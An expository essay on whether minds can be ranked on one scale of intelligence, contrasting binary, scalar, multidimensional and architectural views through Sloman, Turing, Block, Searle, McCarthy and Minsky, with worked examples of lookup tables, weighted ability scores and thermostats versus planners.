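# Is There a Single Scale of Intelligence? The Case for Comparing Minds by Architecture

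## What are the ways of comparing minds?

Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all compare minds. They ask whether an animal or a machine has a mind at all, how intelligent it is, and what would make one mind superior to another. People mostly talk as if every mind, human or not, has a place on one scale from dull to brilliant. Some researchers reject that assumption, including the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, who in 1984 proposed studying a whole space of possible minds. Two opposed arguments about AI now rely on similar ideas. One is that AI may be dangerous because possible minds vary so widely, and the other is that superhuman AI is a myth because "smarter" has no single meaning.

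People who compare minds usually take one of four views, often without noticing which. On the *binary view*, a system either has a mind (or intelligence, or understanding) or lacks it. For example, someone might say that a dog has a mind and a thermostat doesn't.

The *scalar view* places minds on one line from less to more intelligent. A headline announcing that an AI model has reached the level of a bright undergraduate reflects this view, as does the question of how much further along the line the model will get. The scalar view is easy to confuse with the binary one because English uses "intelligent" for both. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that in debates about thinking machines, the word means something like having thought or reason at all, rather than having more intelligence than someone else. A person can hold both views by placing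 a threshold somewhere on the line.

The *multidimensional view* describes a mind as a profile of many abilities, each of which may vary separately. The profile is like a school report, in which a pupil has separate marks for arithmetic, drawing and French, and the arithmetic mark does not determine the others. On this view, someone who says that one mind is better than another needs to specify which abilities they mean.

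On the *architectural view*, minds differ first in which mechanisms they contain and how these connect, and only then in how well they perform. Suppose a moth turns towards a lamp as soon as the light reaches its eyes, and has no mechanism for comparing two possible flights beforehand, the way a person can compare two routes home. Calling the moth a poor planner would be misleading, because it has no planning mechanism at all. We would instead ask which mechanisms it has and what each makes possible.

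### Same answers, different mechanisms

A system's *architecture* is its information-processing mechanisms and the connections among them. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) defines it by the number and types of interacting components and by what they contribute to the capabilities of the whole. Two small programs show why the concept is useful.

Two programs multiply whole numbers from 0 to 9. The table program stores all 100 products and looks them up. The adding program stores no products; to multiply 7 by 8, it adds 7 to a running total eight times. Both get every product right, so a tester who tried every pair and saw only the answers could not tell them apart. But corrupting one entry in the table makes one product wrong, whereas a fault in the adding step makes nearly all of them wrong. The table program also can't multiply 12 by 13, because it has no entry for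 that product, while the adding program can do it with more steps.

So the architecture matters most in untested cases. It also determines which questions make sense. Sloman gives the example of a computer without a file manager, the component that organises stored files. It makes no sense to ask how efficiently such a computer defragments its files. A profile of abilities might show a zero for that task, which would look the same as the score of a computer with a very bad file manager.

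Trained AI systems provide real cases for comparison. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and the other to compute its last digit exactly, then combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this explanation is partial. Still, a pupil and the model can both write 95 after computing it in quite different ways, and the model's own description doesn't reveal the difference.

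*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how networks that behave the same way can differ in mechanism. The researchers took 30 small neural networks that had learned to report, without error, whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or an even number of ones. In each network, they replaced the activity of chosen units with the activity that a different string had produced, and looked for the smallest group of units whose replacement changed the answer to match that string in more than 90% of trials. The smallest group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The paper also compares a network that has internal loops with one that is a simple chain. Both have the same relation between input and output at the moment when the output responds, so no number of trials that only set the input and read that output can tell them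 apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

A difference of one or two units between networks that count ones is much smaller than a difference between kinds of mind. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) used "architecture" chiefly to mean the large-scale division of labour in a system, as in the architecture of a building or a large organisation. Engineers who build neural networks use the word more narrowly, for the layout of layers and connections before training, and networks with the same layout can acquire different mechanisms as they learn. The small networks support a more limited but quite secure conclusion, that someone can know all of a system's answers on a task without knowing how it reaches them.

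Such hidden differences can have consequences. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines networks whose layers only multiply and add. The connection strengths in these networks can drift continuously, changing the internal representation while every output stays the same. The rearranged networks differ in how sensitive they are to noise, so, like the two multiplication programs, they are equivalent only while conditions don't change.

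### Profiles, weights and dominance

Even someone who cares only about performance has trouble ranking minds on more than one ability. For example, three imaginary minds might have these scores from 0 to 10 on navigation and language, in that order: A (9, 2), B (4, 6) and C (10, 7).

C is better than A and B at both navigation and language, so it *dominates* them. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better at navigation and B is better at language.

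To rank A against B, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts. If navigation has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and language has weight 1 − *w*, then A's total is 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w* and B's is 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 2*w*. The totals are equal when *w* = 4/9, so A ranks higher if navigation's weight is above 4/9 and B ranks higher if it is below.

| Weight of navigation | A's total | B's total | C's total |
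|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 4/9 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 |

C comes first whatever the weights, but the order of A and B depends on the weights chosen, which the scores don't determine. A ranking in which some pairs can be compared and others cannot is called a *partial order*. Height gives a complete order, because any two people are either the same height or one is taller.

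Even with equal weights, the ranking of A and B depends on the units. Suppose a second tester records the same language results on a scale from 0 to 20, so that A becomes (9, 4) and B becomes (4, 12). A's average was higher before, by 5.5 to 5, but now B's is higher, by 8 to 6.5, although neither mind has changed. Such a change of units doesn't affect C's lead, because dominance depends only on which mind scores higher on each ability. But dominance can change if the list of abilities changes. If we add a third ability on which B scores 8 and C scores 5, C no longer dominates B.

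Dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities gets longer. If abilities varied independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominated the other would be 1 in 2 for two abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Dominance should be more common than that among people, because their scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together (psychologists summarise this tendency in a statistic called the general factor). For designs in general, Sloman expected in 1996 that comparisons would be more like the one between A and B, producing an analysis of trade-offs, often along several dimensions, instead of the yes or no people had hoped for.

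### From Descartes to Turing

The binary and scalar views are much older than computers. The scalar view goes back at least to the ladder of nature, which medieval thinkers developed from Plato, Aristotle and later Greek philosophers. It ranked God at the top, followed by angels, humans, animals, plants and minerals. People who speak of "higher" and "lower" animals still use its vocabulary. The ladder cannot accommodate a pair like A and B, because it places every kind of thing above or below every other.

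In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes instead proposed two tests for telling people from machines in human form. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* includes the passages in Massey's translation. The first test is language. A machine might utter words when somebody touches it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test is action. A machine might do some things better than people do but would fail at others, because each action needs its own arrangement of parts, while reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in every situation. Descartes thought it impossible in practice for one machine to hold enough arrangements to cope with everything in life.

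Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals, which outdo people at some tasks and show no skill at others. He argued that if their successes were a sign of mind, they would have more mind than any human being and "would do better at everything". Since they do not, he concluded that they have no mind and that their skill is like that of a clock, which measures time more exactly than people can. This argument assumes that mind is one quantity and that more of it raises every ability. In the example, a being with more mind than B would have to score like C, so A, with its 9 and its 2, cannot have more mind than B. Descartes goes further and gives A none. His sharp line between minds and mechanisms thus depends on this scalar assumption. Without it, A could have a mind that is good at navigation and bad at language.

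In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. He wrote that answering the question by the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to settling it by opinion poll, which he found absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

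*The Mind as Machine*, a textbook chapter on the origins of AI, links Turing's game to Descartes because both men looked for intelligence in language and general reasoning. Descartes thought a machine would need a special part for each action and would therefore run out of parts. He could not have foreseen Turing's answer, which is that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, given a suitable program, so one mechanism can do the work of many. This removes the objection about parts, but it does not prove that a computer can reason.

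Turing's imitation game compares machines by what they do. Turing raised the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from a person, and so fail the game despite thinking. He called this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. In a 1981 paper, Block disputed the idea that success would prove a great deal. He imagined a team of programmers who list every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. A simple machine searches the list for conversations that begin as the present one has, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block said this machine would converse sensibly about anything but have the intelligence of a toaster.

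Block's machine works like the multiplication table program, but on a scale that nobody could build. If the interrogator has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, fifty turns give 10^150 sequences to prepare for. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, disputes the lesson he drew and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. The table program and the adding program differ whichever side is right. The dispute is about whether that kind of difference should govern the use of the word "intelligent".

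Block did not require intelligent minds to work the way human minds do. He also imagined Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work on different principles, and he thought that denying them intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". If he is right, some mechanisms are too poor to count as intelligent, but those that do count need not resemble one another. The question Sloman proposed in 1996 suits this variety. Instead of asking what a mind is, as older philosophers had, he wanted to ask how many different kinds of mind there are and how their architectures and capabilities differ.

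## Why did some researchers in the 1980s reject the question "can machines think"?

Sloman had proposed this programme twelve years earlier, while he was a philosopher at the University of Sussex. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), he asked researchers from several disciplines to describe the space of possible minds, meaning all the designs for a mind that could exist, whether or not evolution or engineers ever produce them. He claimed that no single major boundary in this space separates things with minds from things without.

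People who believe in a single boundary between things with minds and things without have to decide where it goes. They could draw it at language, learning or feeling, and each choice would put different animals and machines on the side with minds. Sloman wanted researchers to study the many smaller divisions between designs instead of looking for one line, though he also rejected a smooth continuum. On the binary view, someone who asks "Can machines think?" is asking which side of the line machines are on. If there is no single line, nobody can answer until the questioner says which abilities they mean.

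Sloman later told the science writer Philip Ball that other researchers had largely ignored this work. Ball disagreed, and the idea has had later admirers. *The Universe of Minds*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), starts from the task Sloman had set and surveys several classifications of mind designs. *The Space of Possible Minds*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018), credits Sloman with the phrase in its title. But Yampolskiy also thought it necessary to propose a new field for the study of minds, which he named "intellectology". Thirty years after Sloman's request, apparently no established field was doing what he had asked for, so his complaint had some basis.

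### A cluster of capabilities

Sloman's case against a dividing line is easiest to follow when he applies it to the word "understand". *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) begins with a filing cabinet, which contains information but understands nothing. Copiers and card-sorters are more active but also understand nothing. A suitably programmed computer, however, obeys commands, answers questions and paraphrases stories. Sloman asks whether it understands its symbols or whether they have meaning only for the people who use it.

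Sloman replied that "understanding" covers a cluster of capabilities, and that different people, animals and machines may have different subsets of them. He thought looking for a definition was fruitless. Instead, he listed thirteen conditions that typically hold when something uses symbols to refer to things in a world, and asked how a machine might meet each one. Nine of them are below.

| Condition | How machines stood in 1985, according to Sloman |
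|---|---|
| It builds complex symbols from simple ones by rules | Most computer languages allow this |
| It links symbols to objects, properties and actions | Ordinary computers do, within their own memory |
| It refers to abstract things such as numbers | Ordinary computers do, by counting and calculating |
| It has symbols that express "if" | Ordinary computers do, in conditional commands |
| It tells true formulas from false ones by examining the world they describe | Ordinary computers do, for their internal states |
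| It notices errors in stored symbols and corrects them | Some AI programs for vision and planning do something like this |
| It derives new symbols by inference | AI programs do, in a restricted and mostly uncreative way |
| It extends its language as its needs grow | Many computer languages are extendable, but deep concept formation is some way off |
| It uses symbols to form goals and consider possibilities | AI planners do in simple ways, but without desires of their own |

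The link between a symbol and an object can be quite simple. A computer instruction may contain the address of a location in the machine's memory, and carrying out the instruction makes the machine read or change that location. For Sloman, this is the most basic kind of reference, in which a symbol refers to an object, for a particular machine, if it makes the machine's activities involve that object. A label reading "invoices" has no such effect on a filing cabinet unless somebody reads it. The computer therefore gives its symbols a primitive kind of meaning, however people interpret them. Sloman even thought that a computer uses number symbols much as a young child does, since a child first learns number words as just a memorised sequence for counting.

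A computer may use 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", but nothing in its circuits determines which is which, and its calculations would be the same if the labels were swapped. For example, an operation might give 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If 1 means "true", this operation is "and", because the result is true only when both inputs are true. If 1 means "false", the same operation is "or", because the result is false only when both inputs are false.

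To break the symmetry between truth and falsity, Sloman looked at what else a system does with its stored statements. It might check them and discard those that fail, so that "true" comes to mean able to survive thorough checking. He found a deeper asymmetry in the connection between beliefs and desires, because true beliefs generally help a planner get what it wants. The connection is loose, since a true belief combined with a false one can lead to a disastrous plan, but it does at least distinguish truth from falsity, provided the system wants something.

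Existing computers had no wants of this kind. Sloman considered that a major gap, because what people understand matters to them. To match people in this, a machine would need mechanisms that create and compare motives and, for full flexibility, mechanisms that create new motive-creating mechanisms. If years of experience had shaped a machine's preferences in this way, it would be hard to argue that it had only its programmer's desires. A machine without any of this might understand well enough to be a slavish servant, but Sloman would not have trusted it to run a large company or look after children.

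He was less strict about whether a machine needs a body. He imagined one program with cameras, mechanical arms and a computer terminal, and another with only the terminal but nearly all of the same internal machinery. The second program could still think about the same world, much as a blind and paralysed person can, or as palaeontologists think about animals they have never met. For its symbols to refer to a particular object, such as the Tower of London, it needs some causal connection with the world, perhaps through other speakers. Without one, it could think only about an abstract world that might resemble ours.

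Sloman thought it pointless to ask which combination of these conditions amounts to real understanding, because different combinations define different concepts. If each of the thirteen conditions could be present or absent independently, there would be 2^13, or 8,192, combinations. The true number is smaller because some conditions presuppose others, but English still has only one word for all of them. Suppose one person says that a system understands if it can draw inferences, and another also requires it to have motives of its own. They will disagree about whether a planning program that draws inferences but has no motives understands, even though they agree on every fact about the program.

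### McCarthy and Minsky

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed ascribing mental qualities separately, "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind". He reasoned that the machines of the time had only a few such qualities, and different machines had different ones. He refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

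McCarthy considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. It can help even a programmer who has the complete listing of a program, because the programmer usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and simulating its interactions with its environment might be a billion times too slow. It may be quicker to work out which false belief the program has and then look for the code that produced it.

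McCarthy gave more everyday examples in a 1983 draft, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*. Someone who says that the dog wants to go out is not claiming that the dog knows it is a dog, or even that it knows what it wants. The instructions for an electric blanket warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot. McCarthy approved of the word, but thought the control could have at most three thoughts: that it is too hot, too cold or all right. He saw no reason to say that a thermostat believes it is a thermostat.

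McCarthy divided self-consciousness in the same way. In people, it includes knowing facts about one's own body, observing one's own mental processes and having wishes about them (a smoker may wish not to want a cigarette), and regarding oneself as one believer among others. Some of these are easy to program and others are hard, so he called many programs partially self-conscious. He answered the question about thinking machines by saying that some machines have some intellectual qualities to differing extents.

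Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, was more impatient with words like "understand". His 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't* described a program that Daniel Bobrow had written in 1965 to solve algebra problems written in ordinary English. It could work out how long a jet flying at 600 miles an hour takes to cover the 3,000 miles from New York to Los Angeles. It relied on a couple of hundred facts about words and on tricks such as guessing that "is" means "equals", and it didn't know that "age" has anything to do with time. Minsky asked whether a few hundred thousand tricks might capture a meaning if a few hundred could not. He felt no obligation to define "understand", since people had been trying for five thousand years and the word now mostly caused confusion.

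Minsky asked what a person knows when they know what "three" means. A child can count three objects, match them one by one against a standard set, or see them as a pair and a single one, or as a square with a corner missing. Minsky thought it foolish to ask which of these is the real meaning. Each has its uses, and a person who gets stuck with one can switch to another. He argued that neither a machine nor a child could understand numbers if confined to a single definition.

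Minsky also noticed that early AI programs did not become capable in the order people expected. James Slagle's 1961 program got an A on an MIT calculus exam using about 100 facts. Terry Winograd's program, around 1970, needed roughly a thousand fragments of knowledge to rearrange children's building blocks, along with more kinds of knowledge and more ways for its parts to interact. Success at calculus was therefore a poor sign of general thinking power.

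*The Foundations of Psychology*, which the AI researcher Jon Doyle revised from a 1982 report, concerns all possible organisations for minds. Doyle suggested that such a study might not need to define "mind" first, since biology manages without a definition of "living things". The comparison is helpful but limited. Biologists can postpone the question of whether viruses are alive because little of their work depends on it, but people who want to know whether a machine thinks may have reasons to need an answer sooner.

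These writers all took positions on what machines could do. Minsky thought it would take a long time to make machines as smart as people, but he dismissed every argument that it was impossible. McCarthy said that machine intelligence was not limited to the human level.

### Behaviour and the giant lookup table

Turing had offered a test of behaviour that did not depend on settling what ordinary words mean, but Sloman thought that behaviour alone was not enough. Like Block, he imagined a machine that passes the test by looking up prepared answers, but his worry was that such a table "might produce nasty surprises later". Most of the indefinitely many true statements about what a person would do in other circumstances are false of the table.

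If a machine fails 1% of the questions in a large pool, it has a 37% chance of answering 100 random questions without a mistake, and a 5% chance of doing so with 300. A long test can therefore give good evidence of a low failure rate, but only for questions from that pool. To predict how the machine will handle a different kind of question, someone would need to know how it works.

Sloman therefore recommended explaining a system by how its design works, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the design stance. Dennett also describes an intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires. He thought this was justified whenever it makes behaviour easier to predict or explain. Sloman thought it was risky to treat a system this way based on its behaviour alone.

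Dennett nevertheless defended Turing's test. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, quoted a long passage from Dennett's 1985 chapter "Can Machines Think?" for an AI mailing list. In the chapter, Dennett complained that philosophers had misused the test. Turing had meant it as "a philosophical conversation-stopper", strong enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic, but philosophers had responded with the arguments over definitions that he had hoped to prevent. Dennett explained how such a test works with a mock test for a great city. On a randomly chosen day, a visitor must be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports contest, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that has these things will almost certainly have a great deal else, though greatness doesn't consist of them.

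Dennett concluded that the unrestricted test was "plenty strong if well used", in Firschein's summary, and that weakened versions of it were everywhere. He and Sloman disagree less than they seem to, because their claims are compatible. Dennett makes a claim about evidence, that an interrogator who may ask anything will expose any lookup table that people could really build. Sloman holds that passing the test is not the same as understanding, and that a reliable prediction needs a reason to expect success in new situations.

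The test has not ended the debate, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, programs in an annual competition at the end of the twentieth century came nowhere near Turing's standard, and fairly unsubtle questions exposed them as machines. Large language models do far better. Some people now say these models have passed the test and therefore think, while others agree that they have passed but deny that they think. They disagree about what passing shows, which is the kind of argument Dennett blamed philosophers for prolonging.

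### Searle's line

John Searle, another philosopher, thought that the distinction between thinking and not thinking was real, and that computer programs didn't think. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. If a story said that a man was served a hamburger burnt to a crisp and stormed out without paying, the programs could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so.

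Searle then imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the shapes of the symbols. Some of the writing is a story and some is questions about it, although he doesn't know this. He follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has everything the program could give a computer, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

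A common reply was that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese. McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), comparing the man to Mr Hyde and the process in his head to Dr Jekyll. He accepted that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but argued that Jekyll might if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

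Searle accepted that machines can think. He wrote that people are thinking machines, and that Martians with brains made of different material might think too. In his view, whether a system can think depends on whether it has physical causal powers equal to those by which the brain produces understanding. He compared a program with a computer simulation of lactation, which produces no milk.

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. He said he understood stories well in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. His car and adding machine, he said, understood nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". His argument relied only on cases where understanding was clearly present or clearly absent. He also objected to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If they have beliefs, he argued, minds are everywhere,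 and AI cannot explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

McCarthy replied that he ascribed beliefs to some machines but not to others, such as telephones and light switches. He ascribed them only when doing so was the best way for someone to describe the system, as when a parent tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into turning off the furnace. This answers the charge that minds would be everywhere, but it does not meet Searle's requirement that the difference between the mental and the non-mental be in the systems themselves, because McCarthy's criterion depends partly on what an observer knows.

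Sloman's reply was more conciliatory. He agreed with Searle that how a system produces its behaviour is relevant, and that a mind needs machinery with the right causal powers. But he said those powers mattered because they made the system reliable. A computer that depended on a man in a room to carry out millions of steps could go wrong whenever the man got tired, bored or stubborn. Sloman thought Searle had refuted only the extreme thesis that *any* way of running a suitable program would produce understanding.

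This doesn't fully answer the argument, since a tireless and perfectly accurate Searle would still know no Chinese. Sloman's list of thirteen conditions provides a better reply. In the hamburger story, the rules combine symbols and produce correct inferences, but the process has no desires and nothing in the story matters to it. One could say that it meets some of the conditions but not others, and that Searle's "nothing" is an exaggeration. But Searle also considered a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, and said that he could sit inside it, following rules as before, without understanding anything. Presumably he would say the same of a robot that met all thirteen conditions, if a program was all that made it work, so he and Sloman disagree about more than the use of a word.

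### Vague edges and clear cases

Searle's point about clear cases shows a gap in Sloman's reasoning. Day turns into night without a sharp boundary, but noon is still clearly day. Likewise, "understanding" may have vague boundaries and still clearly apply to some things and clearly not to others.

Suppose a system understands if it meets at least *k* of the thirteen conditions, and reasonable people choose different values of *k* between 4 and 10. They would disagree only about systems that meet between four and nine conditions. "Can machines understand?" would then have a definite answer as soon as somebody built a machine that met ten.

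Sloman relies on a clear case when he says that filing cabinets understand nothing. In his abstract, he also defends the claim that suitably programmed computers can manipulate symbols that they themselves understand, which sounds like a "yes" to the kind of question he rejects. His argument is strongest for the disputed systems in the middle, which included most of the interesting machines of 1985, because the clear cases at either end do not settle how we should describe them.

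Counting conditions also makes sense only if no single one is decisive. Searle in effect adds a fourteenth, the right causal powers, and holds that a system without them understands nothing even if it meets all the other conditions. Sloman's list can't prove him wrong, because Sloman compiled it from things a system can do with its symbols. But Sloman challenged anyone unsatisfied with the list to "describe precisely what is missing", and Searle can't say which powers of the brain produce understanding, only that some do.

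Consciousness is the most plausible candidate for a decisive condition. Experience might be like a lamp on a dimmer switch, which can be bright or faint but is either giving light or not. A bee's experience may be much poorer than a person's, but either there is something it is like to be the bee or there isn't. If so, there would be a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, even though there was none for abilities such as inference and planning. Consciousness and such abilities also need not go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a fancy robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding a language.

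Sloman knew that some readers would still ask whether a machine really feels pain, even after a detailed description of how it resembles a human being and how it differs. He called this a "seductive question". People point inwards at their own pain and ask whether the machine has *this*. Sloman thought they were making the same mistake as someone who points at a spot in the air and asks whether a finger will be in *this* place in five minutes. The Earth moves, so there is no fixed place for the finger to return to, only a network of relations between things, although the question seemed perfectly good before Einstein.

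The comparison shows that a question can feel clear and still be badly formed, but it doesn't show that the question about pain is badly formed. Physicists could give up fixed places because they had a theory that described motion without them and fitted all their measurements. Nobody had a comparable theory of experience in 1985. Someone who thinks pain is either present or absent can therefore accept Sloman's whole account of understanding and still believe in one major boundary.

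Sloman conceded that describing machines would not settle the whole question about them. He thought the question was ultimately an ethical one, "not just a factual one", and that it called for a practical decision about how to treat them, "if they leave us any choice". McCarthy hoped to avoid that decision. In his 1983 draft, he advises against giving machines emotions, because people already have enough trouble working out their duties to one another and to animals.

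But a decision about how to treat a machine seems to depend on the question Sloman wanted to replace. Most people think it wrong to hurt a dog because the dog feels pain, and they would think anyone who decided otherwise was mistaken about the dog. If a machine could suffer, deciding to treat it like a filing cabinet would be the same kind of mistake. The machine's owners could learn a great deal from Sloman's list about what it can do, including whether it has desires they might frustrate, but they would still want to know whether frustrating those desires would make it suffer.

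## Why did Aaron Sloman also reject a continuum of intelligence?

In a 1984 paper, Sloman also rejected the view that having a mind is all a matter of degree, which people often adopt when they give up the line between minds and everything else. On this view, a thermostat might have a tiny amount of mind, a dog more, and a person more still. Sloman claimed that the space of possible minds contains many discontinuities, where minds differ by having or lacking a mechanism rather than by having more or less of a quantity. He also thought that the space has many extremes, whereas a line from less to more intelligent has only two ends.

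A music box shows what Sloman meant by a discontinuity. It plays the same notes in the same order whatever happens around it. A faster mechanism or a longer tune wouldn't let it wait for a singer who has lost her place. To do that, it would need a conditional test, a step that checks something and determines what happens next based on the result.

Talk of degrees can hide differences in architecture. Sloman (2010), in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, discusses programs that check their own states. A program might compare the numbers in two of its memory locations, which one could loosely call introspection. By that standard, nearly every program and every living thing is self-conscious to some degree. Sloman thought that most designers mean something else by "self-conscious." The program that compares two numbers loses the result as soon as it has acted on it. To register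 that it is working on a hard problem, or that it has come no closer to a solution, a system needs a part that runs alongside the others, describes their activity in general terms, and stores the descriptions for later use. Engineers could build such a part out of conditional tests, but they would have to arrange the tests in a particular way rather than simply add more of them.

### A thermostat and two planners

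Suppose a house is at 14°C at noon, and the family wants it at 20°C when they come home at six. An hour of heating raises the temperature by 2°C, and an hour without heating lowers it by 1°C. Heating costs 30 pence an hour until three o'clock and 10 pence an hour after that.

A thermostat that checks the temperature every hour and turns on the heating whenever it is below 20°C will heat the house from noon until three and from four until five. The house is warm enough at six, and the heating has cost £1. With a better thermostat that checked every second, the heating would also cost £1, because nothing in the thermostat represents six o'clock or the price of electricity.

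A planner has a clock, a list of prices and a way of representing schedules that it has not carried out. The heating can be on or off in each of the six hours, so there are 64 possible schedules. The planner calculates the final temperature and cost of each one. Of the 22 schedules that would make the house warm enough, the cheapest costs 60 pence and uses all three cheap hours and only one expensive hour.

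Suppose the family wants a plan for the whole day in quarter-hours. There are about 8 × 10^28 possible schedules, and at a million a second the simpler planner would need more than two quadrillion years to compare them all, but it would start anyway. A planner that monitors its own planning records how much it has searched and whether its best schedule is still improving. When the search stalls, it switches to planning in three-hour blocks, which leaves only 256 schedules, and then adjusts the best one. A programmer could have given the simpler planner a faster method from the start, but the planner would have used that method on every problem, suitable or not.

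| | Thermostat | Planner | Self-monitoring planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it respond to a window that someone has left open? | At its next check | When it next makes a plan | When it next makes a plan |
| Does it compare schedules before acting? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it abandon a search that is getting nowhere? | It has no search to abandon | No | Yes |
| Does it compare today's planning with yesterday's? | It has no planning to compare | No | Yes |

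Scoring these three devices 1, 2 and 3 would hide the thermostat's advantage with the open window. It would also suggest that the planner is halfway between the other two, which doesn't mean anything. Counting mechanisms doesn't help either, because the thermostat has one for reacting and the planner has one for planning, so both would score 1.

A single number can preserve the differences if it works as a code. Suppose a device gets 1 point for reacting, 2 for planning and 4 for monitoring its planning. Each total identifies one set of mechanisms. A device that plans and monitors its planning gets 6, and one that plans and reacts, such as a planner with a built-in thermostat, gets 3. But if we swap the points for reacting and monitoring, these two devices swap scores, although neither has changed. The scores identify designs, as bus numbers identify routes, and a higher score doesn't mean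 more of anything.

### Gaps in a staircase

Discontinuities alone don't refute the scalar view, because a scale can have gaps and still rank everything on it from lowest to highest. The medieval ladder of nature had gaps of this kind.

Sloman rejected a continuum of intelligence, even though the layers in his own model of the human mind could easily be numbered from 1 to 3 and treated as a scale. His 2002 paper describes three layers that probably evolved at different times. The oldest contains reactive mechanisms, which respond automatically to triggers. Above it is a deliberative layer, which can consider what would happen if the animal took different actions. The newest is a meta-management layer, which monitors the other two and partly redirects them. Some animals may have only the bottom layer, or the bottom two.

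Such a scale works only if every design adds its parts in the same order. The planner in the example has no reactive mechanism for cold rooms, so it isn't just the thermostat with one more part. Designs can also differ in how their parts connect. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) describes software by Catriona Kennedy that protects a computer system from intruders. If each monitor watched only the one below it, nothing would watch the top one, and an intruder could disable it unnoticed. Kennedy's monitors watch one another as well as the system, and they can repair any part that has changed, so an intruder would have to disable all of them at once. A count of layers wouldn't show this difference, because it comes from how the monitors are connected.

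So Sloman's argument against a single scale depends on the many extremes as well as the gaps. The space has to branch.

### Small steps in evolution

Evolution usually proceeds by small changes, which seems to be evidence against gaps between kinds of mind. If every animal differs only slightly from its parents, a continuous series of ancestors should connect an animal that plans with one that doesn't.

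In his 1996 paper, Sloman separates changes within a continuous region of designs, such as a steady increase in processing speed, from changes that cross a discontinuity, such as adding deliberation to a purely reactive system. A small change can be enough to cross a discontinuity, and Sloman doesn't claim otherwise. For example, a thermostat might predict the temperature an hour from now if the heating stays on, and switch the heating off early if the prediction is too high. It considers only one future. If we add a prediction for the heating being off, and a rule that picks the better of the two, the device compares alternatives before acting, which makes it a very small planner. Going from two futures to 64 only extends the comparison it already makes.

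Considering two futures instead of one hardly improves the heating at first, so performance could rise smoothly while the mechanism changes in kind. This reconciles Sloman's discontinuities with gradual evolution, but it also means a discontinuity can make very little difference when it first appears.

A difference in mechanism may matter more once a system has more memory. One of Sloman's examples is a mechanism that can build symbols inside symbols to any depth. Suppose two programs interpret phrases such as "Anna's sister's dog". One has a separate rule for each length of phrase, up to three names or nouns. The other has a single rule that lets any owner have an owner. If both have memory for only three words, they perform equally well. With twice the memory, the second program can interpret "Anna's sister's neighbour's cousin's dog's collar", but the first still stops at three words.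 Sloman writes that such a mechanism allows unbounded depth "in principle". The qualification is necessary because every real system has limited memory.

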